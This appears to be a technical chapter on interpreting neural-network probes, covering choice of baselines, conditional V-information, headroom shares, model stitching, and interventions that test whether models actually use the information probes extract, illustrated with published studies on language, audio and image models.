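A conditional score measures the gain over a particular baseline, and the same representation can score very differently over another. In the four-word language, BR, which holds both the word and the context, gains 0.5 bits over a baseline of the word, 0.811 bits over the context and nothing over a copy of itself. All three values are correct, so an experimenter has to choose the baseline that fits the question and then judge how large the gain is.

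### What each baseline rules out

A gain over a baseline shows that the probe would not have done as well with the baseline alone. The table lists five common baselines.

| Baseline | What a gain rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | The probe only recognises the word | Position, neighbouring words, or processing of the word itself |
| An earlier layer | The probe could already extract the information there | New context, or a more convenient arrangement of old information |
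| An untrained network | The architecture alone mixes words and positions usefully | Anything that training changed |
| Features of the input text | The probe only learned surface cues from its labels | Knowledge from training, computation, or cues missing from the features |
| Another model's representation | The other model makes the same information available | Differences in content or only in form |

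When the baseline is an earlier layer, the interpretation of the gain depends on how much of that layer the probe receives. A later vector is a function of all the vectors in the earlier layer. If the baseline includes all of them, the later vector adds no mutual information, so any gain comes from the computation between the two layers. If the baseline includes only the current word's vector, some of the gain may come from information in the other words' vectors.

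Using an untrained network as the baseline tests what training contributed. Cao, Sanh and Rush compared a trained BERT encoder with a reset one in this way. The result of any such comparison depends on the random weights, so averaging over several sets of them is safer.

A baseline removes only the information that the probe family can extract from it. The encrypted representation S determines the tag, but BR still adds a full bit to S for linear probes. A richer baseline also doesn't always give a smaller gain. The context bit R provides more information when added to the word than it does alone, so an experimenter can't assume that the richest baseline gives the most cautious score.

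Text features can outperform the probe. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) probed a language model's internal states for information about the paths it did not choose in small symbolic worlds. The probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs of worlds, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. A follow-up experiment revealed a related problem: identifying the chosen path can be enough to work out the unchosen one by elimination.

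Sion then changed the data so that such a baseline could not help. The two worlds in each pair had the same choice, the same two alternatives and the same vectors for those alternatives, but different correct answers. A decoder that receives only these inputs has to give the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time. With this design, decoding from the model's states was 52.1% accurate, not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18).

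### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.3 might be nearly everything that the input could add to the baseline, or only a small part of it. Garg, in a single-author preprint from October 2026, therefore compares a probe's score with two reference points. Let Y be a numerical property, X the full input, and O the simple inputs that serve as the baseline. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y | O)] / Var(Y)

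ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

headroom = ceiling − floor

Var(Y | O) is the variance that remains in Y once O is known. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest that any could reach from X. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

share = (R² of the probe − floor) / headroom

Suppose a probe has an R² of 0.6. It recovers 12.5% of the headroom (0.05/0.40) if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, but 91% (0.50/0.55) if the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.65.

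The share is a baselined score if the probe receives only the representation, and a conditional share, with the conditional gain as its numerator, if the probe also receives O. With the best possible predictors, the conditional share is at least as high as the baselined one, for the reason given in the previous section, and is at most 1.

Headroom multiplied by Var(Y) is the conditional V-information that the full input adds to O when the predictors return normal distributions with a fixed variance, as in the linear regression example, but the mean can be any function of the input. The conditional share compares what the representation adds to O with what the full input adds.

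Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in individual cells. The probes predicted a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells, and the baseline was sequencing depth, a measure of how much data the experiment collected from each cell. The shares were similar on two datasets, at 57% and 52%, although R² was 0.81 on the first and 0.57 on the second, because sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second.

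### When the data become less informative

The floor and ceiling are usually unknown, but Garg also built a task for which they can be computed exactly. Small transformers learned to combine the results of 32 simulated studies that estimate the same underlying effect, μ. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ², which is the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer never sees. The estimates follow

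xᵢ ~ N(μ, σᵢ² + τ²)

A good estimate of μ gives more weight to precise studies, in proportion to 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). Garg probed for the log of the total precision:

Y = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The baseline O contains only the sampling variances. The full input also contains the estimates, and the more they differ, the larger τ² is likely to be. To find the exact floor, Garg predicted Y by averaging it over all values of τ², weighted by their prior probabilities. For the ceiling, Garg weighted the values by their posterior probabilities given the estimates.

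Garg then tested the trained networks on noisier studies, in which sampling variance made up a median of 0.71 of a study's total variance, up from 0.31. The results are for the last layer of the largest network, averaged over five training runs.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional gain, linear probe | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Headroom, linear estimate | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Share recovered, linear | 0.95 | 0.95 |
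| Exact floor | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Exact ceiling | 0.822 | 0.466 |
| Exact headroom | 0.809 | 0.374 |

The conditional gain and the headroom both nearly halve. The shifted inputs contain less information about total precision, and the network recovers the same share of it. Conditional probing alone can't show whether the smaller gain comes from a much worse representation or from less informative data, because it doesn't measure what the full input could add.

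Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The floor rises when the property depends less on the hidden variable. For example, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 reduces a study's precision from 10 to 1.7 if its sampling variance is 0.1, but only from 0.100 to 0.095 if its sampling variance is 10. The ceiling falls when the evidence about the hidden variable becomes weaker. Estimates from noisy studies reveal little about τ² because they disagree mostly due to sampling error. In the experiment, the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08, so most of the loss came from weaker evidence.

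The 95% share overstates how much of the available information the network recovers. Garg estimated the ceiling with a linear predictor, which reached an R² of 0.63 on the original data, but the exact ceiling is 0.822. The low estimate makes the headroom too small, and dividing by it inflates the share. Dividing the linear gains by the exact headroom gives shares of 72% on the original data and 83% on the shifted data. Garg's own figures with exact reference points, using the best of several linear and non-linear probes, are 78% and 82%. Neither pair of figures shows a decline from the original data to the shifted data.

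The 95% means only that a linear probe on the hidden state does nearly as well as one on the features Garg computed from the input, which include a standard estimate of τ². The data processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information, so such a linear ceiling isn't a strict limit. A network could make more information linearly available than the features do, and the share would then exceed 1.

The share stayed steady even though the network's squared error in predicting μ rose twelvefold after the shift. Much of this increase came from harder data, since the error of an ideal estimator that knows τ² rose about sixfold. But the network's error also went from 1.03 to 2.08 times the ideal estimator's, although some of this gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ².

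### Four published claims and a text-only floor

Garg also reexamined four studies of language models, using floors computed without any language model. Three of the floors came from counts of short sequences of letters or words in the text, and the fourth, for a study of the board game Othello, came from a summary of the moves. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg also set it to 1 for the other three studies, which can only lower a positive share.

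The table gives R² for locations and accuracy for everything else. Ranges cover different models or attributes.

| Property | Floor | Probe on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
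| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth: trained on cities, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2 models represent where named places are. This claim holds for the world and the US, where the probes recover between 63% and 77% of the headroom, but not for New York City. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, and the scores are within or below the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

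In Othello, a move can flip the colour of discs already on the board. Li and colleagues (2022) reported that Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves, represents the board. Garg's floor predicts each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring all flips, and is more accurate than a linear probe trained to predict black or white. However, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network stores colours relative to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom, so the network makes the effect of flips linearly available.

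The baseline matters here too. A non-linear probe for black and white recovers 72% of the headroom above a baseline that uses only the square's position and the move number, and 45% when the baseline also includes who placed the disc. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single one is clearly right.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found linear directions that separate true statements from false ones. Within one dataset of number comparisons, the wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's accuracy there is weak evidence for such a direction. Transfer between datasets is better evidence, because wording learned from number comparisons predicts the truth of Spanish translations only at chance, while the probes are nearly always right.

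The claim about users remains undecided. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read four attributes of a user from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The table gives the scores for probes applied after a prompt that asks the model about the user, and all four are within the floor's confidence interval. But Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations while playing users with known attributes, so the text itself reveals those attributes. As Garg points out, such data can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

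Unlike the earlier baselines, counts of letter sequences contain nearly all the information in the text. The floor is low where a predictor can't learn the answer from the probe's training labels, such as when it hasn't learned where Lagos is. The headroom therefore includes both what the language model learned during training and what it computes from the input. A stronger predictor would raise the floor and reduce every share.

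Most of these comparisons are also baselined, because Garg scored the text features and the hidden states separately. A score below the floor therefore doesn't show that the hidden states add nothing to the text. For Othello, however, Garg also trained linear probes on the move features and hidden states together. Adding the hidden states lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for the black and white labels and raised it by 18 points for the relative labels, so the conclusion about Othello also holds under conditional probing. The New York result would need the same test.

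### Emphasis and the embedding layer

Input embeddings are a suitable baseline when the question is about context. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked how well text models can predict which words a speaker will emphasise. They used audiobook recordings in which an algorithm had labelled every word as non-prominent, prominent or very prominent, based on its pitch, energy and duration.

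They trained linear probes on every layer of Qwen3.8 27B, using about 2.1 million words, and chose the best layer on a development set. They then used about 90,000 test words to compare that layer with the embedding layer, which encodes each word without context. The table also includes a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence in both directions.

| Predictor | Accuracy, three labels |
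|---|---|
| Most common training label for each word | 62.0% |
| Linear probe, embedding layer | 62.9% |
| Linear probe, best layer | 66.7% |
| BiLSTM, random word vectors | 66.6% |
| BiLSTM, embedding layer | 66.5% |
| BiLSTM, best layer | 67.8% |

With linear probes, the best layer scores 3.8 points higher than the embeddings. Its lead is 1.1 points when there are only two labels, prominent or not. Both gains are baselined scores, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a separate probe on each layer. A conditional score could be higher if the contextual layer has made the word harder to identify.

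Another of their tests comes closer to conditioning on the word. It uses 948 words that were prominent in some test sentences but not in others. For each word, they measured how often a probe gave a higher probability of prominence to a prominent occurrence than to a non-prominent one. The average was 0.69 for the best layer and 0.52 for the embeddings, where 0.5 is chance. Each comparison is between two occurrences of the same word, so the word's identity can't explain the difference. Position in the sentence doesn't explain much of it either, since a classifier given only the position scored 0.54.

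With a BiLSTM probe, the lead over the embeddings falls to 1.3 points. Even on random word vectors, the BiLSTM is about as accurate as the linear probe on the best layer. A probe that combines the words itself can therefore learn from the word sequence much of what the language model makes linearly available. For this reason, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis base their claims about the representation on linear probes.

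The linear probe's lead of 3.8 points can be judged as a share of the headroom, the gap between the baseline and the highest achievable accuracy. That ceiling is below 100%, because text can't determine emphasis completely. Two people reading the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels, and the most accurate text models in the study reached 68.8%. With 68.8% as the ceiling, the probe recovers 3.8/5.9, or 64% of the headroom, compared with 3.8/37.1, or 10%, if the ceiling were 100%. The 64% is probably too high, because a better text model would raise the ceiling.

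### One representation as the baseline for another

The baseline can also come from a different network. Almudévar and Ortega (ICML 2026) relate this comparison to model stitching, which tests whether one network can continue computing from another's internal states.

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be representations from two networks, and let h₂ be the rest of the second network, which predicts Y from Z₂. Stitching keeps h₂ fixed and trains a simple map s, such as a linear layer, that converts Z₁ into an input for h₂. Let the family V contain h₂ and every stitched predictor h₂∘s, and let L be the expected log loss. Almudévar and Ortega prove that

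I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, inf L(h₂∘s) − L(h₂))

where the infimum is over all the maps allowed. If the second network has a loss of 0.3 bits and the best stitched network has 0.5 bits, the conditional V-information is 0.2 bits. If stitching gives a loss of 0.3 bits or less, it is zero.

When only Z₁ is given, only stitched predictors are available, so the V-entropy is the lowest stitched loss. When Z₂ is given too, h₂ can also be applied on Z₂, so the V-entropy is the smaller of that loss and the loss of h₂. Subtracting the second V-entropy from the first gives the formula.

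The result depends on which representation is the baseline. For example, the input to a network layer can always replace its output, because the layer is a perfect stitching map. The output may not be able to replace the input if the layer has discarded information.

Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image classifiers, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. For each pair, they trained stitching maps in both directions and divided the accuracy of each stitched network by that of the original. The two ratios were often nearly equal but differed considerably for many pairs, so Almudévar and Ortega use the lower ratio as their measure of similarity. They stitched only networks of the same general kind and did not test transformers.

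No predictor in this family uses both Z₁ and Z₂, so the measure is a baselined difference with negative values set to zero. It can miss information that conditional probing would find. In the four-word language, B identifies the word, while M gives the tag of ambiguous words and is 0 for w1 and w2. Each on its own leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the tag.

To stitch B into M's predictor, we can map w1 to +1, w2 to −1 and the ambiguous words to 0. The stitched predictor is right about w1 and w2 and guesses the rest, so its loss is 0.5 bits, the same as M's. In the other direction, we can map +1 to w1, −1 to w2 and 0 to the point halfway between them, which again gives a loss of 0.5 bits. The stitching measure is therefore zero in both directions, although B and M together determine every tag and each adds half a bit of information to the other.

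This example also contradicts Almudévar and Ortega's claim that Z₂ has no mutual information with Y given Z₁ if the second network's predictor is optimal and stitching matches its loss. Their proof relies on Z₁ leaving no more uncertainty than Z₂. B and M meet this condition because they leave the same amount of uncertainty, but they leave it about different words, so M has 0.5 bits of mutual information with the tag given B.

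## Extractable information and information the model uses

Selectivity, V-information, Pareto probing and conditional probing all measure what an outside predictor can extract from a representation. None of them changes the network, so they can't show whether the network uses the information.

### A coordinate multiplied by zero

Suppose a network for the four-word language has a layer that outputs only B, the identity of the word, as a vector h. The next layer begins by computing Wh + b. Now change the network so that the first of these layers also outputs the tag, t, as +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, and give W an extra column of zeros:

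[W 0][h; t] + b = Wh + 0·t + b = Wh + b

The network's output is the same as before for every possible input, but linear probes now get better results on every measure.

| Measure | B | B with the extra coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Selectivity | −25 | 0 |
| V-information | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| V-information, nuclear norm of at most 1 | 0.274 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Conditional V-information, given B | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

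A larger dataset or a better baseline wouldn't correct these scores, because the new coordinate does carry the tag. An intervention would reveal the problem, since changing t has no effect on the output.

Trained networks also carry information that doesn't matter for their current task. When Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models about one object in a picture, linear probes could still recover the colours and number of the other objects almost perfectly. They point out that a general-purpose model has to be able to answer many questions, so information that is irrelevant to one may be needed for another.

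### Two early experiments

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When the network was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses instead, the probe was 82.9% accurate. Much of this information came from the network's initial pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance and nearly equal.

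In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last-layer vectors, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated both steps until a new classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors.

Linear probes predicted part of speech with 92% accuracy and whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about phrase beginnings barely changed accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). In these tests, BERT's input included the word to be predicted. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, removing information about phrase beginnings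 lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so how much a property matters can depend on the task.

A null result at the last layer doesn't rule out that the model uses the property in another layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. The method also removes only information that linear classifiers can extract. It would remove nothing from S, the encrypted representation, although a later layer with hidden units could recover the tag. Elazar and colleagues write that a model can't use a property if a probe can't predict it, but this holds only if the rest of the model is no more powerful than the probe.

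### Tone of voice in audio-language models

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) combined V-information with interventions to test whether four audio-language models use prosody, the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. These models convert a recording into vectors and pass the vectors to a language model. One dataset, IViE, contains 430 recordings of short sentences read as questions or as statements. Two others, CREMA-D and VESUS, contain sentences repeated in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices.

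Peng and Nuchged took the language model's state at the position just before its answer. To choose a layer, they used the logit lens, which scores words by applying the model's final word-scoring matrix to the state at an earlier layer. They picked the layer whose scores best separated right answers from wrong ones.

V was the family of linear softmax probes with a penalty on large weights. The estimates come from a held-out 20% of the recordings. The maximum is 1 bit for distinguishing questions from statements and about 2 bits for distinguishing the four emotions.

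As a control, they shuffled the labels and got an estimate of about zero. They conclude that the bits reflect structure and not the probe's capacity. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, because any probe trained on shuffled labels would give an estimate near zero or below on held-out recordings, however much it had memorised.

To measure use, they compared the model's answers when it was given only a transcript, the audio, or a transcript that names the tone of voice. For example, on another emotion dataset, Audio-Flamingo-3 had an average recall (the share of each emotion's recordings that it labelled correctly, averaged across emotions) of 0.207 with the transcript, 0.680 with the audio and 0.991 with the tone named. The gain from the audio was therefore (0.680 − 0.207)/(0.991 − 0.207), or 60%, of the gain from naming the tone. This ratio has the same form as Garg's share of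 the headroom, but uses the model's own answers instead of a probe's.

| Dataset | Model | V-information (bits) | Range recovered by the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IViE | Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 36% |
| IViE | Phi-4 | 0.41 ± 0.19 | 31% |
| IViE | Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.23 ± 0.28 | 30% |
| IViE | DeSTA2.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| CREMA-D | Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.56 ± 0.06 | 48% |
| CREMA-D | Phi-4 | 0.93 ± 0.09 | 23% |
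| CREMA-D | Audio-Flamingo-3 | 1.75 ± 0.08 | 92% |
| VESUS | Audio-Flamingo-3 | 1.55 | 43% |
| VESUS | DeSTA2.5 | 1.49 | 59% |

The gap is widest for DeSTA2.5 on IViE. A linear probe can tell questions from statements perfectly, but the model answers "statement" for every recording. On VESUS, Audio-Flamingo-3 has 1.55 bits of V-information, which means the probe typically gives the right emotion a probability of about 73%, but the model's own answers have an average recall of only 57%.

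V-information also poorly predicts how much of the range a model recovers. Audio-Flamingo-3's V-information is only 0.2 bits lower on VESUS than on CREMA-D, but it recovers 43% of the range on VESUS and 92% on CREMA-D. Peng and Nuchged conclude that seven of the eleven model-dataset combinations show underuse, meaning that the model represents the right category but doesn't fully express it.

The evidence is weaker for the other three models on IViE. The dataset has three pairs of sentences, and in one pair the question and the statement also differ in a pronoun (*You live in Ealing?* and *We live in Ealing*). The words alone therefore determine the label for a third of the recordings, which provides up to 0.33 bits. Intonation may account for little of the 0.23 to 0.41 bits measured for these models. Conditional probing with the transcript as the baseline would remove the contribution of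 the words. This problem doesn't affect the emotion datasets, and it can't explain DeSTA2.5's full bit.

### Changing the state

The interventions took two forms. In direction injection, Peng and Nuchged computed the average state for each of two classes, such as angry and neutral, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state:

h ← h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Activation patching replaced the state with the one from a matching recording of the opposite class. The remaining layers were then run, and the log-odds of the two answers were measured. All 18 direction-injection tests and all 36 activation-patching tests moved the log-odds in the predicted direction.

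The injections changed the model's answers too. On CREMA-D, the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni called angry rose from 37% to 76% with α = 1 and to 100% with α = 2. A model that always answers "angry" would score 100%, so the rise doesn't mean that Qwen2.5-Omni had become better at recognising anger. Peng and Nuchged report that strong injections also pushed some recordings of the opposite class over the boundary, and describe the effect as a bias towards one answer.

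They also acknowledge that injection doesn't prove that the unedited model fully uses the state. They had chosen the layer where the state already pointed most clearly towards the answer words, so the added direction may partly consist of the answer itself. The tests do show that the state, unlike the coordinate multiplied by zero, can influence the answer.

DeSTA2.5 on IViE is again the exception. Injection with α = 1 raised the odds of "question" by only about a third, and no tested value of α changed an answer. But patching in the state from a question raised the odds more than a thousandfold. If the log-odds depended linearly on the state, the two methods would have the same average effect, so the model's later layers evidently depend on something that the difference in averages doesn't capture. The information may well raise the odds of "question" when the speaker asks one, but from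 so low a starting point that the model still answers "statement".

### Whether extractable information is knowledge

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt argues that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", whether or not the system uses it. He reasons that people adapt one network to many tasks and may never look at its original predictions. Someone who builds on a middle layer needs to know what that layer makes available. He accepts that causal studies matter for explaining a particular model's predictions, but thinks results about extraction are worth having as basic science.

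On this view, the tag counts as available in the network with the extra coordinate, because anyone who replaced the zeros with other weights could use it immediately. That wouldn't be possible with B alone. Ravichander and colleagues also recommend probing for this purpose, although they reject it for finding out which information a model relies on.

Choosing V to match the model's architecture may narrow the gap between extractable information and information the model uses, but V-information depends on the best weights in the family, and the model has only its own. Peng and Nuchged chose linear probes because the model's word-scoring matrix is also linear. The architectural bottleneck principle similarly gives a probe the form of an attention head. In Phi-4's state on CREMA-D, a linear probe finds 0.93 bits about emotion. The model's own word-scoring matrix, applied to the same state, ranks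 a recording of a given emotion above one of another emotion only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%.

We could match V more closely to the network by restricting it to the network's own later layers and the forecasts that ignore the input. The coordinate multiplied by zero would then add no V-information. However, running the rest of the network from any layer gives the same answers, so every layer would have the same V-information. The measure would then test only the model's answers and could not locate information inside the network.

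In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties that this debate tends to conflate: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable by later stages, and whether those stages use it. Mutual information measures only whether the state carries information. V-information adds an assumption about which formats are usable. Baker and colleagues classify linear decoding as evidence that a system could use a state, and say that it can't show whether the system does.

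Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain area that receives activity from a neighbouring area but plays no part in processing a particular feature. Its activity would still carry information about that feature, just as the extra coordinate carries information about the tag.

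Baker and colleagues don't rank evidence of use above evidence of usability, because usability helps explain how a system could perform a task, while use helps explain how it actually does. Hewitt's position is therefore defensible as an account of what others can extract from a network, but it doesn't justify inferring from a high probing score why the network gave a particular answer.

### What a claim of use requires

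A claim that a model uses information has to name the behaviour that the information is supposed to affect. Testing which of two words DeSTA2.5 chooses may give a different result from testing the probabilities behind that choice. Fedzechkina and colleagues similarly found that a model's scores for its most likely next words could reveal a sphere's size and material when the question was only whether the picture contained a blue sphere.

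The experimenter then has to remove the property and show that doing so harms this behaviour more than an equally large random change does. The harm should also come from losing the property itself, not something correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by attaching the correct labels to the altered vectors and retraining the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing dependency information had also destroyed other information.

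A further test is to replace the property's value and check that the output changes as if the input had the new value, in both directions, while answers about other properties stay the same. Using states from real inputs is safer than making large artificial additions, which can push a network outside its normal range. Baker and colleagues cite both kinds of evidence for the brain area associated with faces. Stimulating it makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

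If removing the property has no effect, the network may still hold it in a form the method can't detect, or may have used it at an earlier layer. An intervention's success also depends on how the experimenter located the property, since Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps succeeded even on randomly initialised networks.
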